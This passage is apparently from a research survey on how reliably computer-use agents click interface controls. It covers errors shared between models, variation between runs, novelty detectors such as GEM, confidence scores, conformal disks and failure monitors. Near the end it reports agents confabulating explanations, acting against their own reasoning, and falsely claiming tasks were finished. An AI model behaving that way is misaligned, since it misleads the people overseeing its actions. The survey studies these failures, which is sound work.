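There is evidence that different models make the same clicking mistakes. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors of ten models on five sets of tasks. Between 74% and 88% of the wrong clicks landed on another interface element instead of the background, whereas random clicks would have done so only 23–39% of the time. Most of these wrong clicks were far from the target relative to its size, so slight errors of aim can't explain them. When at least two models got a task wrong, two or more of them chose the same wrong element in 55–79% of cases.

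This suggests that models tend to click certain controls by mistake. A control that misleads several models probably also misleads one model repeatedly, but *ConClick* didn't test this, because it compared single answers from different models. It also doesn't distinguish between misunderstanding a control and confusing two similar icons.

The result matters for the obvious remedy of asking a second model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, and that adding evidence from a second model's hidden states improved detection. Models that operate interfaces may share more errors. The percentages aren't comparable, because ten models form 45 pairs that could make the same error, but a developer shouldn't assume that a second model won't misread an icon in the same way as the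 first.

Repeated clicks can agree on a spot outside the target's box and still be correct. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) checked what rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-v2 would do. For the stronger models, about 21% of the rejected clicks in its sample had the right outcome, with a plausible range of 13% to 32%. Some hit a part of the target outside the box, and others hit a second control with the same function. Duplicate controls can also produce harmless disagreement. If a program has two Save buttons, an agent that understands both might split its samples evenly between them.

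### When whole runs differ

The same comparison is possible for complete tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld's desktop tasks. Over ten runs, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but in all ten on only about 36%. So on roughly 42% of the tasks, the same agent with the same instruction sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

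The researchers then looked for causes. In one test, they changed only the desktop's time zone and appearance, for example with a new wallpaper, a larger cursor or different icons. In another, they used GPT-5 to rewrite the instructions to specify what the scoring program would check. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which an agent succeeded.

| Agent | Average single run | All three runs | All three, changed desktop | All three, clearer instructions |
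|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 55.7 | 67.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 38.2 |

Clearer instructions helped all three agents, and GPT-5 most. The cosmetic changes hurt Claude, while the smaller drop for GPT-5 could be chance.

Random sampling explains only part of the variation. The researchers removed it from three smaller models by having them always choose the most probable token. Two became more reliable, but Qwen3-VL-8B became less reliable. With sampling removed, it succeeded in 29.3% of single runs but completed only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. Small differences in the computer's behaviour can still make two runs diverge. Agents also choose different plans from one run to the next. Advice drawn from earlier runs made GPT-5 and Kimi somewhat more reliable but at first made Claude less reliable.

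Disagreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of a misread control. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe failures that illustrate this. When asked to make Times New Roman the default font, GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the scoring program required a change for all future documents. Kimi was asked to add a note to a slide and added a comment instead of speaker notes. Both agents may have understood the controls they used but interpreted an ambiguous request in a way the scoring program did not accept. Asking the user about the request, rather than the control, would have settled either case.

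Consistent failure can also mislead by suggesting that an agent misread a control it understood reasonably well. In one example, Claude was asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", and it turned off dimming. The scoring program checked a different setting, the delay before the computer counts as inactive. An agent that did this in every run would fail every time, with perfect agreement between runs.

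How much runs vary also depends on the task. *ComponentBench* repeated 278 short tasks that mostly involve one kind of control. For four models using a browser tool, 90–97% of the tasks passed in at least one run were passed in both. In the longer office tasks of *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs, so comparing its scores would not have revealed a problem.

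Repeating a whole task is also difficult when one run can affect the next. Mehta's agents only searched and read, so their runs didn't interfere with each other. In the museum, the first run would archive record 214 and the second would restore it by clicking the same tray. A harness would need to reset the program or give each run its own copy, which is often impossible with a live account. Sampling ten clicks without executing them avoids this problem, but it can reveal doubt only about the next action.

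## Can an agent detect that an interface is unfamiliar?

If an agent is confidently wrong about the museum's tray, its probabilities look normal and its repeated clicks agree. A novelty detector might still flag the screen, because it compares the screen with the agent's training data and doesn't rely on the agent's confidence.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An agent can be right or wrong about a control in either kind of program:

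| | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar program | In a photo program it knows well, the agent clicks the bin icon and the photo moves to the trash folder. | The user has switched on permanent deletion, so the same click destroys the photo. |
| Unfamiliar program | In the museum's program, the agent clicks the printer icon and the record prints. | The agent clicks the tray to download the record and archives it instead. |

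A perfect novelty detector would flag both clicks in the museum's program, interrupting the agent over an ordinary printer icon. It would not flag either click in the photo program, so it would give no warning about the destroyed photo. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that novelty detection usually treats new cases as material to learn from, not as errors.

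Novelty makes errors more likely. In the test by Nayak and colleagues, UI-TARS-72B's success rate fell from 33.7% in common programs to 18.5% in rare ones. At those rates, on a test with equal numbers of questions about common and rare programs, 55% of the agent's wrong answers would come from rare programs, but so would 35% of its right ones. A detector that identified rare programs perfectly would therefore predict errors with an AUROC of only 0.60.

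### Distance from the training data

A model converts each screenshot and instruction into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar inputs tend to get similar embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how detection works.

Suppose the embeddings of the training screens have an average of (10, 4), which is the centre of the training data. The first number has a standard deviation of 4, and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Two new screens arrive, A at (18, 4) and B at (10, 8). B is more unusual, because it is four standard deviations from the centre, while A is only two. Many training screens differ from the centre about as much as A does, and hardly any differ as much as B. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance would rank A as more unusual, because A is 8 units from the centre and B is 4.

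The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For an embedding $x$ and a centre $\mu$, it is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the two numbers in the example vary independently, the distances are

$$D(A) = \sqrt{\frac{8^2}{16} + \frac{0^2}{1}} = 2, \qquad D(B) = \sqrt{\frac{0^2}{16} + \frac{4^2}{1}} = 4.$$

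This is also a way of estimating density, meaning how closely the training examples crowd around a point. If the embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

$$\ln p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}D(x)^2 + \text{constant},$$

so a larger distance means a lower density.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build a detector for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They calculated a centre for each class of image and scored new images by their distance from the nearest centre. They tested it on a network trained to classify photos of animals and vehicles, with photos of house numbers as the novel images. The distance had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the network's highest class probability. Using several of the network's layers and slightly altering each image raised the distance's AUROC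 to 0.99.

House numbers are easy to detect because they look nothing like animals. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped. Similarly, if an agent's training never required it to tell an archive tray from a download tray, the two icons may have almost the same embedding, and no measure of distance could then separate them.

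Li, Lu and colleagues also found that keeping only the most informative directions in the embedding raised the distance's AUROC by over ten points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one kind of novel image worked poorly for others. To choose the right directions, a developer would therefore need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar interface the agent will encounter.

### GEM

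Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted distance-based detection to computer-use agents in *GEM*. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on AITZ, a collection of steps from more than 70 Android apps, and embedded each step's screenshot and instruction together as a single vector. Then they calculated the centre of these embeddings and each step's Euclidean distance $d$ from it.

The distances fell into several clusters, which a single threshold would fit poorly. GEM describes them with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

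$$p(d) = \sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(d \mid m_j, \sigma_j^2).$$

Each curve has its own weight $\pi_j$, mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. A statistical criterion that penalises extra curves determines how many to use. When a new step arrives, GEM accepts it if its distance lies within three standard deviations of any curve's mean:

$$|d - m_j| \le 3\sigma_j \quad \text{for at least one } j.$$

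If a step's distance from the centre is outside the ranges GEM accepts, the agent stops and alerts the user. For example, if the training distances cluster around 4 and 9, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster, GEM accepts distances from 2.5 to 5.5 and from 7.5 to 10.5. It flags a step at 6.5, even though many training steps are farther from the centre.

Reducing an embedding to its distance from the centre discards its direction from the centre. In the earlier example, a screen at (10, 12) is 8 units from the centre, as A is. GEM would treat the two identically, although the Mahalanobis distance is 8 for the new screen and 2 for A.

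Wu, Cheng and colleagues tested GEM by mixing unused AITZ steps with each of eight other datasets in turn. The detector had to accept the AITZ steps and flag the rest. They compared GEM with five existing methods, three based on embeddings and two on the uncertainty of the agent's output.

| Other dataset | Accuracy of best existing method (%) | Accuracy of GEM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl (phone) | 78.2 | 99.4 |
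| OS-Kairos (phone) | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Meta-GUI (phone) | 76.6 | 100.0 |
| ScreenSpot-Mobile (phone) | 65.5 | 100.0 |
| Omniact-Desktop (computer) | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| ScreenSpot-Desktop (computer) | 46.5 | 96.9 |
| Omniact-Web (browser) | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| ScreenSpot-Web (browser) | 74.8 | 100.0 |

GEM beat the best existing method by 23.7 points on average and added only 0.05 seconds to a step that otherwise took 0.77 seconds. Output entropy was a poor indicator of novelty, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.67, so the agent's uncertainty changed little when it was given inputs from another dataset.

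The desktop results are worse than they look. GEM scored 100% in five comparisons that all included the same AITZ steps, so it must have accepted all of them as familiar. Its errors were therefore all steps from other datasets that it wrongly accepted. The published accuracy and precision imply that GEM accepted about 44% of the Omniact-Desktop steps and 46% of the ScreenSpot-Desktop steps. A detector that accepted everything would have scored 93% on the ScreenSpot-Desktop comparison, because most of the steps in it came from AITZ.

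The perfect scores are also hard to interpret because of what counted as out-of-distribution. Wu, Cheng and colleagues define the term to include both new apps and instructions the device can't carry out, such as a request for a function it lacks. In the test, however, they counted every step from another dataset as out-of-distribution, using phone datasets to represent new apps and computer and browser datasets to represent unsupported functions. A step from AndroidControl, which covers 833 apps, counted as unfamiliar even if AITZ contained the same app. GEM may therefore be detecting differences between datasets, such as the shape of the screenshots or the wording of the instructions. The test also contains nothing like ConflictGUI's impossible instructions. These come with ordinary phone screens, so GEM might classify them as familiar.

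GEM's accuracy on the phone datasets was between 94% and 99.8% for five models but only 33% for two versions of an agent called OS-Atlas. Wu, Cheng and colleagues attribute the low score to OS-Atlas's earlier training, which included most of those datasets. If so, much of what the test labelled unfamiliar was familiar to OS-Atlas, and GEM correctly accepted it. A developer who doesn't know everything a model was trained on can't easily tell which of a detector's alarms are false.

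Within AITZ, the agent tended to succeed more often on steps farther from the centre, so a large distance was not a sign of error there. Wu, Cheng and colleagues suggest that distant steps are easier to learn because the model is less likely to confuse them with others.

GEM can also be used to decide when to call a stronger model. On a mixture of AITZ and OS-Kairos steps, the trained agent alone chose the right action 49.38% of the time. When GPT-4o took over the steps that GEM flagged, this rose to 58.78%. For clicks, the rate rose from 45% to 55%.

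This is a real benefit, but GEM separated AITZ from OS-Kairos perfectly in the main test. If it did so here too, GPT-4o handled all the OS-Kairos steps and none of the others. The gain would then show that GPT-4o is better than the smaller agent on OS-Kairos, but not that GEM can tell which steps within a program the agent is about to get wrong.

### What the accessibility tree could add

For an agent that reads the accessibility tree, a missing name is a weak sign that a control is unfamiliar, because many ordinary controls have no name. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined two collections of Android screens. Of the elements that needed a written description, 17.74% had one in Rico, from 2017, and 57.27% had one in AndroidControl, from 2024. In AndroidControl, only 27% of inputs such as text fields and switches had one, or 31% counting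 the hints that some text fields display.

Some elements without descriptions are only decorative, so a fairer measure counts only the elements people used. In AndroidControl's demonstrations, 30% of the textless buttons and icons that people tapped had no description. An agent that stopped at every control without a description would often interrupt the user.

Missing descriptions didn't distinguish new apps from familiar ones either. AndroidControl's test data includes apps that are absent from its training data, and description coverage was 54.8% for these, compared with 55.2% for test cases that resemble the training data. A missing description could still be a useful warning that the agent may misread a control, since the agent has less information about it.

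Generic names, such as "image" or "button", are rarer. These and similar placeholders made up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% in AndroidControl. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found them with a list of rules, which can't catch a fluent but wrong description.

An unrecognised role may only reflect how a developer built a control, because programmers often create their own versions of standard buttons under new class names. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also looked up the ancestor classes of Rico's elements, the roles of 11% of the elements changed. *Affora* (2026) describes a similar problem on the web. It built the same tasks in plain HTML and with eight libraries of ready-made controls, and agents' success differed systematically between versions.

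A conflict between a control's label and its picture could be more informative, as when the museum's tray looks like a download icon but is named "Archive" in the tree. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a case where a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking page, and the screenshot and the tree gave an agent different information. The agent recognised the dialog from the screenshot but clicked in the wrong places. When it used the tree, it failed to see that the dialog blocked the page and tried to use the controls behind it.

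Comparing the sources will also produce false alarms, because accessibility data can be out of date or wrong. *Tactile* (2026) describes a system that gives agents access to this data, but leaves stronger checks between the accessibility tree, the visible text and the picture to future work. The nearest experiment, the cropping check by Zhang and colleagues, tested whether a chosen control had the right label, not whether the interface was new. No study appears to have tested whether missing names, unknown roles or conflicts between label and picture signal that an interface is unfamiliar.

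### When an update changes the look or the function

A visual redesign can cause a detector to flag an interface as unfamiliar even when every control works as before. *MAGNET* (2026) gives the example of the Twitter icon becoming an X. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that the steps were the same in 44% of them. It also cites a finding that 74.6% of paired screens from different versions look different. The two figures come from different samples, so they don't give a false-alarm rate, but a detector that reacted to any visual change would probably flag many tasks the agent could complete as before.

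*TimeWarp* (2026) presents the same websites in six designs from different eras, keeping the tasks and data the same. Researchers could use it to test a novelty detector by checking whether the agent does worse on the designs the detector flags as unfamiliar.

Some warnings about an interface's unfamiliar appearance would be justified even if every control still did the same thing. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tested seven agents with 42 kinds of interface disturbance, some of them visual, and found that common disturbances lowered task success and increased unsafe behaviour.

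Missed alarms are more dangerous because nothing prompts the agent to slow down. A familiar symbol can have a new function within the same program. *HATS* (2026) gives the example of a "+" button that creates a folder in one place and adds a contact in another. If the training data contains many "+" buttons on similar screens, the embedding may look ordinary in both places.

In *REBASE*, Wu, Huang and Zhao (2026) measured a version of this problem with agents that replay steps recorded on earlier runs. For each step, the agent stores the control's role, label and position. The researchers recorded steps in nine Android apps, then updated the apps. In 62.2% of executions, a step that the update had broken still matched a control by role and label, so the agent carried on and noticed the mismatch only three steps later. Agents with the outdated steps succeeded on 37.6% of attempts, compared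 with 47.7% for agents with no recorded steps.

Comparing the old and new accessibility trees helped repair steps that had failed. A stronger model could repair 27.4% of these steps when given only the stored description of the control, and 79.1% when also given a list of the changes in the tree around it. But the list is empty if an update changes what a button does but not its name, role or surroundings. *REBASE* therefore also compares the screen after each action with the one it recorded earlier. This catches the mistake only after one wrong click, and in the museum example one click is enough to take record 214 off the public website.

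## Do confidence signals carry over to other models and software?

Suppose a developer has found a score that catches most of one agent's wrong clicks in Photoshop and wants to use it in the museum's program. The developer could reuse the choice of score, the threshold at which the agent stops, or a probe trained on Photoshop clicks. Even if the choice of score carries over, the threshold or the probe may not.

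Most of the evidence is about the choice and comes from Argus, Kumar and colleagues' benchmark for comparing scores across models and software. Argus applies 27 scores to four open models (agents with public weights) on four sets of click tasks: ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G (desktop screenshots) and part of UI-Vision. For each task, the researchers recorded one ordinary click, five random samples, three clicks with the instruction reworded and three with the screenshot slightly altered. The scores draw on these clicks, the models' internals and their stated confidence. Only eight of the scores are available for the closed models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose internals are hidden.

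Because Argus scores clicks by position, its results show whether signals of a missed target carry over, not signals of a misread control.

### Comparing two rankings

For each combination of model and dataset, Kumar and colleagues ranked the scores by AUROC. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ scores, where $d_i$ is the difference between a score's two ranks, it is

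$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here are the eight shared scores on OSWorld-G for an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and for GPT-5.4:

| Score | Qwen AUROC | Rank | GPT-5.4 AUROC | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of sampled clicks | 0.774 | 1 | 0.608 | 6 | 25 |
| Share of samples near the ordinary click | 0.772 | 2 | 0.619 | 5 | 9 |
| Number of places the samples hit | 0.771 | 3 | 0.608 | 7 | 16 |
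| Agreement across altered screenshots | 0.677 | 4 | 0.590 | 8 | 16 |
| Agreement across reworded instructions | 0.667 | 5 | 0.620 | 4 | 1 |
| Stated confidence, one stage | 0.622 | 6 | 0.703 | 2 | 16 |
| Similarity of the sampled text | 0.539 | 7 | 0.674 | 3 | 16 |
| Stated confidence, two stages | 0.538 | 8 | 0.770 | 1 | 49 |

The squared differences add up to 148, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 148)/(8 × 63) = −0.76. (Ranking the two values of 0.608 in this order reproduces the published figure.) The best score for GPT-5.4 is the worst for Qwen. A developer who chose semantic entropy because it worked best for Qwen would get an AUROC of 0.608 on GPT-5.4, where another score reaches 0.770.

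A rank correlation doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are. Qwen's top three scores are within 0.003 of each other, so their order hardly matters, but swapping them would still change the correlation.

### Changing the software or the model

| Comparison | Pairs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same open model, different datasets | 24 | 0.79 |
| Same dataset, different open models | 24 | 0.69 |
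| All pairs of open combinations | 120 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a closed model, same dataset | 12 | 0.08 |
| All pairs of closed combinations | 66 | 0.13 |

For a fixed open model, a confidence score that does well on one dataset usually does well on another. The correlation is highest, at 0.969, for the agent POINTS-GUI-G-8B between OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. Even so, the best score on ScreenSpot-Pro is SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads the hidden state, while the best on OSWorld-G is a distance-based score. The difference matters little in practice, because SAPLMA still reaches 0.800 on OSWorld-G, compared with 0.820 for the distance-based score.

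A score that works well on some datasets sometimes fails on another. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, semantic entropy has AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.77 on three of the datasets but only 0.505, about chance, on ScreenSpot-Pro. A developer who had tested it only on the first three would have had no reason to expect this. A high average correlation can hide such a failure because many of the 27 scores rank about the same across datasets, including some that are poor on all of them.

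Scores based on hidden states were the most stable. They ranked first in 13 of the 16 open combinations, but their performance depended heavily on how they were calculated. The plain Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.58. Subtracting a second distance, measured from a background group of examples, raised them to between 0.68 and 0.86.

This stability applies to the method of training a probe, not to any one trained probe. Kumar and colleagues trained each probe on labelled clicks from one model and dataset, and tested it only on that model and dataset. The developer in the museum therefore has good reason to try a probe there, but Argus provides no evidence that the Photoshop probe will work without new labelled clicks.

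The best score also depends on whether the developer wants to separate right clicks from wrong ones or rank the wrong ones by how far they missed. The same score was best for both in only two of the 16 open combinations.

### From open models to closed ones

The average correlation between Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the closed models is 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37. The interval includes both zero and a moderate positive correlation, so the data don't rule out some carryover.

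The average also hides strong correlations in both directions. Four of the 12 correlations are statistically significant on their own. Two are positive (0.81 and 0.88, both for Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two are negative (−0.76 for GPT-5.4 and −0.74 for Gemini). The open model's ranking is therefore sometimes a good guide and sometimes largely reversed, and a developer can't tell which without testing the closed model.

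Using fewer scores doesn't explain the drop, because the average correlation among the four open models on the same dataset is still 0.616 with just the eight shared scores. But Kumar and colleagues compared the closed models with only one open model, and a different open model might have matched them better.

The closed models' rankings barely agree with each other either, so hidden internals can't be the whole explanation. The value of stated confidence, for example, varies enormously. This table gives the AUROC of confidence stated in one stage, with the model's click accuracy in brackets:

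| Dataset | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.556 (87.0%) | 0.524 (45.2%) | 0.966 (44.7%) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.711 (36.7%) | 0.695 (34.1%) | 0.817 (31.3%) |
| OSWorld-G | 0.703 (66.7%) | 0.478 (36.3%) | 0.880 (31.1%) |
| UI-Vision | 0.723 (48.5%) | 0.516 (36.9%) | 0.636 (44.4%) |

Gemini's stated confidence appears to identify nearly all its errors on ScreenSpot-v2, while Claude's is slightly worse than chance at identifying its errors on OSWorld-G. But it is hard to conclude much about how well these models recognize their own errors without knowing why two of them miss more than half of the easy clicks in ScreenSpot-v2.

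### Wrong clicks or wrong coordinates?

The four open agents, some of them small, score between 88% and 96% on ScreenSpot-v2, so 45% for Claude and Gemini seems too low to reflect how well they can find its buttons. On the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7%, more than twice the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in Argus.

Part of the difference comes from the tools available. Kumar and colleagues allowed one answer per click, without zooming or running code. They note that GPT-5.4 reaches 85.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it can repeatedly crop and enlarge the screenshot. Zooming helps with tiny icons in professional programs, but its absence is a less convincing explanation for failures on the larger controls of consumer software.

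The models may also have found the right control but written its position in the wrong units. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) asked models for pixel coordinates on 1,024 × 768 screenshots. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead, and scored 3.1%. Converting its answers to pixels raised its score to 78.1%. The same conversion raised Qwen3.8 Max's score from 2.8% to 55.4%.

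Conversion is sometimes harder than this. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 switches between the two scales from one image to the next when it reasons before answering, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives positions in a shrunken copy of the image. For a similar reason, Jahin and Parvez (2026) had to rescale 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,581 answers on ScreenSpot-Pro in *GUI-Primitives*.

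To prevent such errors, Kumar and colleagues resized images for Claude themselves and used a longer prompt, which cut its answers in the wrong units from about 10% to 1%. Gemini mixed two scales within one pair of coordinates in about 10% of its answers that included a click, and it didn't state its confidence in about half of all calls.

These problems could change what Gemini's AUROC of 0.966 means. Of the 273 answers behind it, 125 had an average risk score of 0.06, and 95.2% of these were right. The other 148 had an average risk score of 1.00, the maximum, and 2.0% were right. A score that recorded only which group an answer fell into would have an AUROC of about 0.97, so finer differences in confidence add almost nothing to the AUROC.

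Kumar and colleagues regard this as a real signal. On their reading, Gemini reported zero confidence in 54% of its clicks on an easy benchmark, and almost all of those clicks were wrong. But 54% is also close to the share of Gemini's calls that had no stated confidence. Kumar and colleagues say they record such cases as missing. If a later step treated them as maximum risk, the score would mostly identify answers that weren't in the requested format, and it would stop being useful once the harness read the coordinates correctly. Rescoring the answers after checking their units, and separating missing confidence from zero confidence, would show which explanation is right.

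Format errors could have the opposite effect on Claude's AUROC. If Claude confidently recognises the right control but the harness misreads its coordinates, the click counts as a confident mistake. Enough of these cases would push the AUROC towards 0.5, even if Claude's confidence tracked its understanding well.

GPT-5.4's results are the least suspect, since it scores 87% on ScreenSpot-v2. Its four correlations with Qwen are −0.76, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.48, which average −0.04. Format errors in the other two models therefore can't fully explain why the confidence signals fail to carry over.

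Newer models will be harder to test this way because they make fewer errors. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.88% on ScreenSpot-v2, or about 27 errors in 1,272 tasks, which is too few to compare many scores reliably. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports that the same model scores 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### A disk around the click

Kumar and colleagues also tried to represent uncertainty as a region of the screen, called a conformal click disk. This is a circle around the agent's click, large enough to contain the target's centre in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

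Suppose nine test clicks missed the centres of their targets by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 15, 400 and 900 pixels. If a tenth click comes from the same mix of tasks, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the ten. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so a disk with a 900-pixel radius around the click contains the target's centre at least 90% of the time. This holds however the model works and however its errors are distributed. But the two bad misses make the disk this large, although seven of the nine clicks were within 15 pixels.

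Similarly, the open models in Argus need radii of 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro to reach 90% coverage. A disk with a radius of 833 pixels covers about a quarter of a 4K display if it fits entirely on the screen. In the museum, even a radius of 132 pixels would probably take in the printer, the star and the tray. The disks can therefore meet the 90% target without helping anyone decide whether the agent chose the right icon.

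The radius can also depend on the agent's uncertainty $u(x)$ about each screen and instruction $x$. The researchers divide each test click's distance by its uncertainty, take the 90th percentile $\hat{q}$ of the results, and set

$$r(x) = \hat{q}\,u(x).$$

Clicks with low uncertainty then get smaller disks. The paper's summary reports a reduction of 40–60%, but its detailed examples show 20–35%. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G, the typical radius falls from 743 to 481 pixels, which is still large.

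A disk of any size also measures only aim, so it gives no protection against a misread control.

### Thresholds in new software

The argument about ten equally likely places depends on the tenth click coming from the same mix of tasks as the other nine. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the proof otherwise breaks down because the new case is no longer equally likely to match each of the cases in the combined data. If most clicks in the museum's program miss by more than 900 pixels, the disk will usually fail there, however carefully the developer measured the first nine.

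A threshold for accepting clicks has the same weakness. Suppose that, at some threshold, 5% of accepted clicks are wrong in common programs and 30% are wrong in rare ones. If nine-tenths of the accepted clicks in the test are in common programs, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, which is within a limit of 10%. In an office where half the accepted clicks are in rare programs, the same agent, score and threshold give an error rate of 17.5%.

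Developers can sometimes correct for this. In the example, they could give each click from a rare program five times its original weight (0.5/0.1) and each click from a common program 0.56 times (0.5/0.9). The weighted error rate is then 17.5%, so they would choose a stricter threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) proves that a form of reweighting restores coverage when the ratio of new to old frequency is known for each input, and says that a large set of unlabelled new inputs can be enough to estimate it in practice. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses weights to reduce the loss of coverage when data drift over time.

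Reweighting can't solve the museum's problem because it needs old examples that resemble the new ones. If no test click came from a program like the museum's, there is nothing to give more weight. Reweighting also assumes that the same input still has the same right answer. If the tray meant "download" in every test program but means "archive" in the museum's, giving the old tray examples more weight would reinforce the wrong answer.

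Wang and colleagues tested SafeGround's threshold on a random split of ScreenSpot-Pro. Both halves contained the same kinds of software, so the test doesn't show whether the threshold works on other kinds. Tests by Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed threshold could fail badly. EvoCUA-8B's average token probability was almost as high on professional software as on consumer software, even though its accuracy on professional software was far lower, so most thresholds on that score would probably accept many of the wrong clicks.

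New software can also cause too many false alarms. In *CURA*, a later paper by several of the Argus researchers, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitor whole desktop tasks for signs of trouble, such as unexpected screens and the agent writing that it is going in circles. They set the alarm threshold using successful runs, so that at most 10% of such runs should trigger an alarm. On OSWorld tasks, 42.3% of failed runs and 6.6% of successful runs triggered one. They warn that a change in the tasks requires a new threshold. In an unfamiliar program, even a successful agent may explore and backtrack more, so alarms set at the old threshold could interrupt it too often.

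The same monitoring study found that token probabilities, which work well for single clicks, did not predict the failure of whole tasks. The reliability of an agent's claim to have finished also varied between systems. On the same 361 tasks, such claims were correct 80.7% of the time for an agent built on Qwen3.7-plus and 44.9% of the time for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

Changing a model's settings might also require a new confidence threshold, because one that suits one setting may be too strict or too lax for another. In *PointerBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 51.6% with reasoning off to 72.7% at the medium setting, though Sacco and colleagues didn't measure confidence.

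The correlation of 0.79 across datasets in Argus is not evidence against any of this. The datasets range from consumer apps to professional programs, but Kumar and colleagues refitted the probes and calibration on each one, using clicks whose correct targets they knew. They tested whether the same kinds of score performed best on each dataset, not whether a threshold set on one dataset kept its error rate on another.

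The developer in the museum would therefore need labelled clicks from the museum's own program. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of accepted clicks are wrong, at a threshold fixed in advance, the developer needs at least 29 accepted clicks with no errors, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A 5% limit requires at least 59. To cover misread controls, someone also has to label each click by what the control did, not by where the click landed.

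## Do an agent's explanations show whether it understands a control?

Most computer-use agents write some reasoning before they act. In the museum example, the agent mistakenly writes that the tray will download the record. A curator who read this could stop the click, but could not spot the mistake from the coordinates 612, 88 alone. However, the text is useful as a warning only if it reflects the evidence the agent has.

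### When an explanation has no basis

An agent confabulates when it fluently explains what a control does without any basis for the explanation. For example, it might write, "In this program, the tray exports the open record as a file," when it has never seen the program before and nothing on the screen mentions exporting. The explanation would be a confabulation even if it happened to be true, because the agent had no evidence for it.

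The explanation "A tray with an arrow usually means download, so this probably downloads the record" is just as wrong about the museum's tray, but it is honest. It gives the real basis for the guess, and "probably" shows that the agent has inferred the function and may need to check it.

The agent might also write that the tray archives records and that the download command is in the File menu, and then click the tray. This reasoning is sound, but the agent doesn't follow it. Huang and colleagues found that some agents in ConflictGUI mentioned a conflict and clicked anyway, and some agents in BLIND-ACT did the same.

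Comparing the agent's reasoning with its click can reveal that last kind of failure but not a confabulation, because then the agent says it will click the tray and does so.

Training data may encourage agents to confabulate. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), the builders of an earlier dataset, AGUVIS, produced its reasoning by giving GPT-4o the instruction, the previous actions and the recorded action for the current step, then asking for a brief "thought". An agent trained on this data imitates explanations that GPT-4o wrote to fit actions it had already been given. *GUI-Libra* lets the model that writes the reasoning choose a different action if it has a good reason, and filters out examples whose reasoning and action don't match.

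### Comparing the reasoning with the action

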